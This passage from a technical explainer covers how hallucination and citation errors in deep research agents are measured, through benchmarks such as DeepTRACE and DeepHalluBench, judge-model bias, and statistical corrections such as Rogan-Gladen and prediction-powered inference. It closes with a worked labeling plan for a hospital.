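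Some of the other figures are hard to reconcile. Perplexity's reports averaged 30.1 statements, and the judge considered 22.5% of them relevant, or about seven per report. If sources supported only 2.5% of those, there was roughly one supported relevant statement in every six reports. But the reports had about six citations each, and 58% of them were accurate, or three or four per report. Nearly all of those accurate citations would have to belong to statements the judge called irrelevant. That seems unlikely, so the figure of 97.5% unsupported needs confirmation before anyone relies on it.

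Two annotators checked the judge on only 100 pairs of statements and sources, and their labels correlated at 0.62 with the judge's. If half of the pairs were supported and the judge erred equally in both directions, that would mean 81% agreement. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues describe the agreement as moderate and acknowledge that using a model for this step limits the framework, but they needed about 80,000 such verdicts, too many to pay people for.

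Errors in these verdicts also affect products differently. A statement passes if the judge finds support in any source, so each additional source makes a mistaken pass more likely. If the judge wrongly found support in any given source 5% of the time, an unsupported statement would pass 17% of the time with 3.6 sources and 61% of the time with 18.3. This would favor GPT-5 over Copilot, but it can't be the main explanation for the ranking, because YouChat listed the most sources and still did badly.

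DeepTRACE leaves out the roughly 15% of links that the software could not read, some because the page was missing and others because it was behind a paywall. A medical statement whose only support is in a subscription journal can therefore count as unsupported, while an invented link does not lower a product's citation accuracy. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3% to 13% of the links from such systems are fabricated, and warns that tests of citation support overestimate reliability when they assume the links work. If 10% of a product's citations were invented and 79.1% of the others were accurate, its true citation accuracy would be about 71%.

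### DeepHalluBench: from the first search to the final report

DeepTRACE can show that a statement has no support, but not whether the agent misread a source early on or added the statement while writing. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the agent's trajectory to find out which happened. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (August 2026) is also about locating faithfulness and citation mistakes within deep research systems.

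Zhan and colleagues' test, DeepHalluBench, looks for four kinds of failure:

- Grounding: the agent makes a claim that its sources do not support.
- Intent: it plans a step that departs from the request, or ignores one of the user's conditions.
- Noise: it finds relevant evidence and doesn't use it.
- Propagation: it plans a step on the basis of an earlier hallucination.

Only grounding failures are hallucinations in the sense of false or unsupported statements. To detect them, the evaluator splits the whole trajectory, including the agent's intermediate summaries, into claims. It checks each claim in the final report against the documents cited for it, and each intermediate claim against everything the agent retrieved. If a cited document does not support a claim, the evaluator searches the other retrieved documents. It classifies the error as a misattribution if one of them supports the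 claim and as a fabrication if none does.

The grounding rate is the share of claims that are fabricated or misattributed. Each total below is the sum of the two published rates.

| | Fabricated | Misattributed | Total | User's conditions ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 22.0% | 18.8% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 22.0% | 18.4% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 22.1% | 4.2% |
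| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 22.8% | 10.5% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 27.7% | Not visible |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 32.0% | 28.5% |

Four of the six agents have nearly the same total but make different mistakes. OpenAI's agent cited the wrong document least often but had the second-highest rate of fabrication. A misattributed citation wastes the reader's time, but the agent did find support for the claim somewhere, while a fabricated claim may have no support at all. "Fabricated" is a strong word for some of these claims, because the category includes true statements from the model's memory if no retrieved document supports them and the evaluator doesn't accept them as common knowledge.

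Propagation was rare, at 0.2% to 1.8% of planned steps. Zhan and colleagues nevertheless describe a "domino effect", based on a separate analysis that linked errors into chains. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain came in the first third of the trajectory. Two false claims were linked when one implied the other, so a chain could be just an invented figure in an early note and the same figure repeated in the final report. The analysis is therefore good evidence that early errors survive, but weaker evidence that they cause new ones.

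To make the test hard, the researchers ran two open-source agents on 322 candidate questions and kept the 75 with the highest hallucination scores. They also altered some solvable questions to make 25 with no answer, for example by changing a date so that nobody fits the description. As with LexAgentHallu, a rate of 22% comes from questions that agents had already handled badly.

Fifty of the questions, including the 25 unanswerable ones, have a definite outcome. The agents got two attempts at each and needed to succeed only once.

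| | Answerable questions correct | Unanswerable questions rejected | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | 0% | 80% | 40% |
| Qwen | 0% | 72% | 36% |
| OpenAI | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| Perplexity | 16% | 32% | 24% |
| Grok | 24% | 8% | 16% |
| Gemini | 12% | 0% | 6% |

An agent that replied "no answer" to every question would score 50%, more than any of the six agents. The two highest-scoring agents came close to doing that, since neither answered any of the answerable questions correctly. A lawyer would worry more about Gemini's result, because Gemini never recognized that a question had no answer.

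### How well the DeepHalluBench evaluator works

Zhan and colleagues tested their claim checker on two public datasets. It was right on 95.2% of claims from FEVER, which draws on Wikipedia, and 87.3% from SciFact-Open, which draws on scientific abstracts. The FEVER result probably overstates the checker's accuracy. The checker accepts a claim without further review when a small specialized model gives a very high score to the evidence for it, and that model's name indicates that its training data included FEVER. The researchers also used FEVER to choose some of the checker's settings. The SciFact-Open result is a better guide to high-stakes work, and its error rate of 12.7% is large compared with the measured grounding rate of 22%. However, the checker is instructed to accept doubtful claims, which should make the measured rate too low rather than too high.

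To check the other parts of the evaluator, two annotators reviewed 20 trajectories containing about 8,800 claims, steps and other units. Their independent labels had a kappa of 0.83. In the first round, they found discrepancies in 71% of the evaluator's output. The researchers revised its prompts, and the figure fell to 46% in the second round and about 4% in the third. All three rounds apparently used the same 20 trajectories, so the 4% reflects performance on cases the researchers had used to tune the evaluator, and a fair test would need new trajectories.

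The trajectories are incomplete. The researchers had no affordable way to get full logs from the commercial products, so they rebuilt each trajectory from what the web page displayed. Grok's page doesn't show the planning steps. If an agent read a document that its page did not list, a claim based on that document would look fabricated.

The annotators had master's degrees in computer science and spent 10 to 20 seconds on each unit. That may be enough to see whether a planned search matches the user's request, but it is very little time for judging a technical claim. Even PhD-level specialists were only 60.8% accurate on test claims that Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, hid among statements from research reports in the specialists' own fields.

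## How far a judge model can be trusted, and how to correct its rate

VeriFact, DeepHalluBench and most of OpenAI's tests take their hallucination rates from a judge model. Researchers usually defend a judge by reporting how often it agreed with people, but a high agreement figure doesn't show whether the judge's rate is too high or too low. A few hundred human labels can show this, and evaluators can use the same labels to correct the rate, although mistakes in the labels carry over into the corrected rate.

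### Three judges with 88% agreement

Suppose people check 1,000 claims and find 200 hallucinations. Three judges each disagree with them on 120 claims.

| | Hallucinations missed | Sound claims flagged | Agreement | Kappa | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 120 | 0 | 88% | 0.52 | 8% |
| Balanced judge | 60 | 60 | 88% | 0.63 | 20% |
| Strict judge | 0 | 120 | 88% | 0.69 | 32% |

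The true hallucination rate is 20%. The strict judge has the highest kappa but overstates this rate by 12 points, so a high kappa doesn't guarantee an accurate rate. The balanced judge's estimate is exactly right, but only because its false positives and false negatives happen to be equal in number when 20% of the claims are hallucinations. If 5% were hallucinations, its estimate would be nearly 11%.

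Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, used a judge whose kappa was close to the strict judge's. They were looking for signs inside a language model that the citation it is writing is false, and they used a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, to label hundreds of citations by two small Llama models. On a sample of 100, the judge agreed with two people almost as well as they agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.68, compared with 0.71).

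The judge labeled 31% of the smaller model's citations and 19% of the larger model's as hallucinated. A kappa of 0.68 doesn't measure how close those rates are to the true ones. The kappa is also uncertain by roughly 0.2 for each model, because the people checked only 50 citations from each. Dassen and colleagues then trained their detector on the judge's labels, so it may have learned some of the judge's mistakes.

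A biased judge can also make two equally good models appear to differ. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulated comparisons with no real difference, where a statistical test should find a difference only 5% of the time. With yes-or-no verdicts, a higher kappa made false findings less common. But in one heavily biased case, tests on the judge's raw verdicts still found a difference about 37% of the time at a kappa of 0.81, which researchers conventionally call almost perfect agreement.

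### Solving for the true rate

Let *h* be the true hallucination rate and *r* the rate that the judge reports. The judge's flags include the hallucinations it catches and the sound claims it gets wrong, so

*r* = *h* × sensitivity + (1 − *h*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *h* gives

*h* = (*r* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) gives this correction for medicine, where the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of the share who are ill.

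Take a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.87 that reports a rate of 30.2%. The corrected rate is (0.302 + 0.87 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.87 − 1), which is 0.172 / 0.77, or about 22%. The same judge would distort other rates by different amounts:

| True rate | Rate the judge reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 13.0% |
| 2% | 14.5% |
| 22.3% | 30.2% |
| 56.5% | 56.5% |
| 80% | 74.6% |

This judge flags 13% of sound claims, so it would report a 13% hallucination rate even for an agent that never hallucinates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show where a judge switches from overstating to understating. Expressed as a true hallucination rate, that point is (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is 56.5% for this judge. Most agents hallucinate less than that, so this judge would usually overstate their rate. A lenient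 judge with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.99 would understate any rate above about 3%.

When hallucinations are rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the judge's specificity. A reported rate of 14.5% corrects to 2% if the specificity is 0.87, but to 0.7% if it is 0.86 and 3.2% if it is 0.88. The formula can also return a negative rate, as it would here for any reported rate below 13%. That can happen by chance, but a clearly negative result suggests that the judge's error rates on these claims differ from those on the claims people labeled.

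### How precise the corrected rate is

Nobody knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly. If a judge agrees with people on 88% of 120 claims, the 95% confidence interval for its agreement extends about 6 points either way, even if the claims are independent.

A judge's errors on claims from the same answer usually aren't independent. If the judge can't open a source, for example, it may misjudge every claim based on that source. Statisticians estimate the loss of information with a design effect, 1 + (*k* − 1)*c*, where *k* is the number of claims per answer and *c* is the correlation between the judge's errors within an answer. If the 120 claims come from 12 answers of ten claims each and the correlation is 0.2, the design effect is 2.8. The 120 claims then provide about as much information as 43 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to nearly 10 points.

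The uncertainty in the judge's error rates also affects the corrected hallucination rate. Suppose an agent has made 2,300 claims, and its evaluators choose 300 at random for people to label. (The numbers are invented.)

| | People: hallucination | People: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the claim | 63 | 30 | 93 |
| Judge passes the claim | 7 | 200 | 207 |
| Total | 70 | 230 | 300 |

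The judge's sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 87%. It flags 604 of the other 2,000 claims, or 30.2%, so the corrected rate is again about 22%.

Lee and colleagues give an interval for this estimate. Write *se* and *sp* for sensitivity and specificity. Let *n* be the number of claims that only the judge has checked, *m*₁ the number of labeled hallucinations and *m*₀ the number of labeled sound claims. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

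[*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + (1 − *h*)² × *sp*(1 − *sp*)/*m*₀ + *h*² × *se*(1 − *se*)/*m*₁] / (*se* + *sp* − 1)²

The three terms in the numerator reflect the uncertainty from having limited numbers of judged claims, labeled sound claims and labeled hallucinations. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, after small adjustments for sample size. In the example it runs from 16.6% to 27.9%. Nearly two-thirds of the variance comes from estimating the specificity, so labeling more sound claims would narrow the interval most.

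This interval is wider than the one from the 300 human labels alone, which put the rate at 23.3%, with an interval from 18.5% to 28.1%. Adding 2,000 judged claims and applying the correction made the estimate less precise. Lee and colleagues work out when this happens. If a judge is equally accurate on hallucinations and sound claims, and can check an unlimited number of them, the correction beats human labels alone only in these cases:

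| Judge's accuracy | True hallucination rates at which the correction is more precise |
|---|---|
| 85% | None |
| 90% | 17% to 83% |
| 95% | 6% to 94% |

A hallucination rate of 2% of an agent's claims is outside all of these ranges. In the paper's test on people's preferences between chatbot answers, none of the seven judges was good enough to improve on human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier set.

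They also give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide. The corrected accuracy there is zero, so the interval is cut off at zero, which makes it narrower. With the same judge and a corrected accuracy of one-third, their formula gives a width of about 21 points for 200 labels, which is a more realistic guide for planning a study.

### Prediction-powered inference

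The same 300 labels can give a more precise estimate. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines a few trusted measurements with many machine predictions, in fields from astronomy to ecology. The method doesn't require the judge's sensitivity or specificity. Evaluators measure how far off the judge's rate is on the labeled claims and subtract that error from its rate on the others.

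In the example, the judge flagged 93 of the 300 labeled claims and people flagged 70. The judge's rate was therefore 7.7 percentage points (23/300) too high. Subtracting 7.7 points from 30.2% gives 22.5%.

The margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of the judge's errors / 300 + variance of its verdicts / 2,000)

Each of the 30 false alarms counts as an error of +1, each of the seven misses as −1, and every other claim as 0. These errors have a variance of 0.117. The verdicts on the other 2,000 claims have a variance of 0.302 × 0.698, or 0.211. Together, these variances give a margin of 4.4 points.

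A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less influence when its verdicts are noisy. The estimate is the human rate on the labeled claims, plus a weight times the difference between the judge's rate on the other claims and its rate on the labeled ones. A weight of 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and a weight of 0 gives the human rate alone. The best weight here is about 0.56, so the estimate is 23.3 + 0.56 × (30.2 − 31.0), or 22.9%.

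| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw rate | 30.2% | 28.2% to 32.2% |
| 300 human labels alone | 23.3% | 18.5% to 28.1% |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 22.3% | 16.6% to 27.9% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 22.5% | 18.2% to 26.9% |
| PPI++ | 22.9% | 19.3% to 26.5% |

The judge's raw rate, 30.2% plus or minus 2 points, has the narrowest interval, but that interval excludes all four of the better estimates, so a study that reported it would be wrong despite its apparent precision.

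Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large random samples, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction. They also prove that for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. These results explain the order of the last three rows.

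How much the judge helps depends on the correlation ρ between its verdicts and people's. If people label *m* of *N* claims, Arawjo gives the number of labels that would be equally precise without a judge as

*m* / (1 − ρ²(1 − *m*/*N*))

In the example, ρ² is about 0.5, so 300 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts give an estimate about as precise as 527 human labels alone would. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 (a kappa of about 0.6), which gives the precision of roughly one and a half times as many human labels. Below 0.2 (a kappa of about 0.43), the judge adds so little that evaluators may as well use the human labels alone.

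### Labels from the wrong claims

Prediction-powered inference works only if the labeled claims are typical of the rest. Suppose the evaluators reuse labels from a benchmark in which half of the claims are hallucinations. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.87, the judge flags 51.5% of that benchmark, so it seems to overstate the rate by only 1.5 points. Subtracting 1.5 points from a flagged rate of 30.2% gives 28.7%, but the true rate is about 22%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give the right answer, because it doesn't use the benchmark's base rate.

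But the Rogan-Gladen correction fails if the judge's sensitivity or specificity changes. Zhan and colleagues' claim checker, for example, was less accurate on claims from scientific abstracts than on claims from Wikipedia. Suppose a judge correctly classifies 95% of both hallucinations and sound claims in one field, but 87% of each in another. If evaluators measure the judge's accuracy only in the easier field and then test an agent in the harder one, a true hallucination rate of 10% will be reported as 20.4% and corrected only to 17.1%.

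The same thing can happen with two agents in one field. Suppose both hallucinate 10% of their claims and the judge catches 90% of these. One agent cites open web pages, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of its sound claims. The other cites journals that the judge often can't open, and the judge wrongly flags 15%. The reported rates are 13.5% and 22.5%. If the evaluators use the average specificity of 0.90 for both, the corrected rates are 4.4% and 15.6%. The correction widens the gap from 9 points to more than 11, even though the agents hallucinate at the same rate.

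Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case in real data. Two judges, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 4, graded biology answers by two older models, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The questions came from a public exam benchmark, so Fiedler knew which answers were right.

| Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5's, in points | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 as judge |
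|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Both judges picked the wrong model, and the shared correction made the mistake two to three times larger. PPI++ picked the right model but nearly tripled its lead. The judges were very poor at grading Gemma 3. Youden's *J* is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, and 0 means no better than chance. The judges scored 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma 3's answers, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's. The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by *J*, so a small value magnifies every other error.

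Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each model before using one set of labels for both. If *J* is low or differs between the models, evaluators should make a weaker claim rather than look for an estimator with a nicer result. A shared correction can mislead even when the values of *J* are similar. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate and the judges' *J* did not clearly differ between them, but the shared correction still put Gemma 3 clearly behind.

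Fiedler's results show little sign that judges favor models from their own family, although the study wasn't a test of this. Gemma 4 underrated Gemma 3 almost as badly as Mistral's model did. Wu and colleagues' medical test also showed no obvious bias when GPT-4 judged its own answers. Arawjo nevertheless lists judges' preference for their own output as a known bias, along with preferences for long and confident answers.

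Evaluators can check whether a judge favors its own model family by labeling claims from that family and from another, then comparing the judge's sensitivity and specificity on each. This takes many labels. If a judge caught 80% of its own family's hallucinations and 90% of the other's, the difference would be barely statistically significant with 100 hallucinations from each.

### Larger judges and better instructions

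A better judge would need less correction, but a larger model isn't always a better judge. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges, from a model with 20 billion parameters to GPT-5.4. Agents planned several tool calls for a business request, such as one about managing contracts. The judges scored each plan on whether it had the right tools, inputs and order, and whether it covered the whole request. A program scored the same plans against a verified solution.

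On hard requests, when the judges couldn't see the solution, all six had agreement rates with the program of 77% to 82%. These rates measure how close the scores were, with half credit for being half a mark off, so the share of exact matches could be lower.

Verma and colleagues tried several remedies. Asking judges to reason step by step added at most 0.3 points. Detailed scoring instructions added up to 6.5 points for one combination of judge and agent. They helped another combination less and made its results worse on hard requests. Even giving judges the verified solution didn't help all of them. GPT-5.4 did 1.5 points worse with it and Gemini 2.5 Pro did 3.9 points worse, perhaps because they followed the solution too closely.

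The ceiling may partly reflect the scoring. The researchers made requests harder by making them vaguer, but the program still scored answers against the original solution. The program also compares the order of tools position by position. If the solution is A, B, C and the agent plans X, A, B, C, every position is wrong and the score for order is zero, even if X is a harmless extra lookup. A judge could reasonably disagree with that score. But people who reviewed 120 hard records agreed with 92.7% of the program's scores, so the scoring probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

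The AgentJudgeBench result is a reason to doubt that a larger model will make up for missing evidence, because a judge deciding whether a dose is right without the drug label is in much the same position as one grading a plan without the solution. But the benchmark covers tool calls, so 77% to 82% is not an estimate of how well judges check facts.

Human-labeled examples can also help a judge. FaithJudge, a 2025 method from the company Vectara and university researchers, checks whether a summary is faithful to its source. The judge's prompt includes other summaries of the same source in which people have marked the hallucinations. This suits a benchmark with a fixed set of sources, but a lawyer's new question has no such examples. Evaluators could instead use labeled answers to similar questions.

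Evaluators can't reuse those examples to measure the judge. Arawjo warns that even reading a few disagreements and adjusting the prompt makes the judge look more accurate on those claims than it is on new ones. A correction based on those claims would then be too small.

### When specialists are the weak point

Every method so far treats the human labels as correct. Suppose a perfect judge flags exactly the 200 hallucinations in 1,000 claims, but the human labelers overlook 60 of them. Compared with their labels, the judge has 60 false alarms, so its specificity appears to be 800/860, or 93%. The Rogan-Gladen correction then lowers the judge's rate from 20%, which is correct, to the labelers' 14%. Prediction-powered inference would do the same.

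Labelers overlook many errors. Huang and colleagues asked specialists to check claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields, which included public health and environmental engineering. Each specialist had published as a first author in the area, chose the three reports they felt most confident about, and knew that part of their pay depended on hidden test claims. The researchers created most of the test claims by altering sentences from the reports to make them false, for example by reversing cause and effect. The others were narrow statements that the researchers had checked against the cited source.

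The specialists were right on 60.8% of these claims, or 87 of 143. The researchers had falsified 120 of them, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 84%. Even if the specialists recognized all 23 sound claims, they caught only 64 of the 120 false ones, or 53%. At the other extreme, if they got every sound claim wrong, they caught 73%. (These figures count a verdict of "inconclusive" on a false claim as catching it.)

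The labelers' accuracy on an ordinary report could be quite different, because most claims there are sound. Apart from the falsified claims, 27% of the claims in the test set were unsupported. But a labeler who misses a quarter to a half of false claims is a poor standard for evaluating a judge model. Disagreement among VeriFact's clinicians had already suggested that labels on errors are the least reliable. Huang and colleagues' test claims are stronger evidence than disagreement, because two labelers can agree and both be wrong.

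### How auditing raised the specialists' accuracy

Huang and colleagues then gave the specialists a different job. An AI agent checked the same claims and, where it disagreed with a specialist, submitted its verdict with evidence. The specialist compared the agent's case with the existing one and kept the stronger. The published percentages give these counts for the first round:

| Specialist's first verdict | Agent's verdict | Claims | Correct after the audit |
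|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The specialists' accuracy rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, higher than the agent's own 72.7%. They accepted most of the agent's good corrections and rejected most of its bad ones, though it led them to abandon four correct verdicts. They fixed none of the 16 errors that they and the agent had both made. Two more rounds with stronger agents raised accuracy to 85.3% and then 90.9%.

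Some of the gain could come from rechecking the same claims, with or without an agent. The three audit rounds together took about half as much expert time as the original labeling, because the specialists reviewed only disputed claims.

Audited labels can favor an agent that helped revise them. Huang and colleagues used versions of their own checking agent, DeepFact-Eval, in the later rounds, then tested DeepFact-Eval against the resulting labels. It scored 83.4%, compared with 55.9% for SAFE, but part of that lead may come from its role in revising the labels. The researchers acknowledge that repeated updates can adapt a benchmark to the agents involved, and plan a new expert review whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts.

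### When the judge is better than its labelers

The evidence that SAFE and OpenAI's grader outperformed people came from reviewing cases where the graders and people disagreed. Huang and colleagues did the same for DeepFact-Eval on SciFact, an older dataset of scientific claims, and the review raised DeepFact-Eval's estimated accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7%.

Reviewing only the claims on which a judge and a labeler disagree overstates the judge's accuracy, because it misses the errors they share. Suppose they agree on 850 of 1,000 claims, and a reviewer examines the other 150 and sides with the judge on 100. If everything they agreed on is correct, the judge's accuracy is 95%. But if both were wrong on 4% of the claims they agreed on, that adds 34 errors, and the judge's accuracy falls to 91.6%. The judge is still more accurate than the labeler, at 86.6%, but it makes about two-thirds more errors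 than the review found.

If evaluators suspect that a judge is better than its labelers, they shouldn't correct its rate with the original labels. They should first improve the labels:

- A reviewer who doesn't know which verdict came from the judge compares the evidence for both.
- The reviewer also checks a random sample of claims on which the judge and the labelers agreed, and the evaluators scale up the errors found there.
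- Hidden claims with known answers show how often the labelers and the reviewer are wrong.
- The evaluators calculate the correction from the reviewed labels and publish the rate from the original labels beside it.

If the reviewer leaves many of the disputes unsettled, a single hallucination rate isn't justified. The evaluators can give a range instead by counting the unsettled claims first as sound and then as hallucinations.

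### Labeling claims in a new field

A hospital that wants to know how often its discharge-summary agent hallucinates could proceed as follows.

**The labeling rules are written using a separate set of claims.** Doctors label 50 to 100 claims together and decide how to handle hard cases, such as a statement that is probably true but missing from the record. The hospital can also use these claims to adjust the judge's prompt, but must then exclude them from the measurement.

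The claims should come from summaries the agent wrote for actual patients, with only one or two from each summary so that they are nearly independent. If the hospital is comparing two agents, it needs a separate sample for each. Doctors should also read some whole summaries, because a sample of extracted claims omits statements the extractor missed and can't give a reliable response-level rate.

**Labeling more of the flagged claims helps when errors are rare.** Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each system and treats 15 as the absolute minimum. At an error rate of 5%, even 30 labels are far too few, because they would cover only one or two hallucinations. If the judge agreed with the human labels on all 30 claims, its true disagreement rate could still be nearly 10%. Measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within 10 points takes about 35 hallucinations, and a random sample would need about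 700 claims to contain that many.

The hospital can save work by sampling flagged and passed claims separately. Suppose the judge flags 8% of 10,000 claims. Doctors label 200 of the flagged claims and find 100 hallucinations, then label 300 of the passed claims and find three hallucinations. The estimated rate is 0.08 × 50% + 0.92 × 1%, or 4.9%, with a margin of error of roughly 1.2 points. Labeling 500 claims chosen at random would give a margin of about 1.9 points. The weights of 0.08 and 0.92 are needed because a simple average of the 500 labels would put the rate above 20%.

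**Two doctors should label every claim**, working independently, without seeing the judge's verdict, and with enough time to search the record. At ten minutes per verdict, 500 claims take the two doctors a combined 167 hours. If that is too expensive, fewer careful labels are probably better than many hurried ones. Some of the claims, including some sound ones, should be tests with known answers, which the hospital leaves out when it calculates the rate.

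A senior doctor uses evidence to settle every claim on which the two doctors disagree. The same doctor then reviews the claims on which the doctors and the judge model disagree, and a sample of those on which they agree, without knowing which verdicts came from the model.

The report should give readers enough to repeat the calculation: the judge's raw rate, the corrected rate with its interval, and the table of the judge's verdicts against the final labels. It should also state how the hospital chose the claims, how often the doctors agreed before the review, and how many labels the review changed. If the hospital later switches judge models, it can run the new one on the same labeled claims. A new version of the agent needs new labels, because it may make mistakes that the judge is worse at catching.
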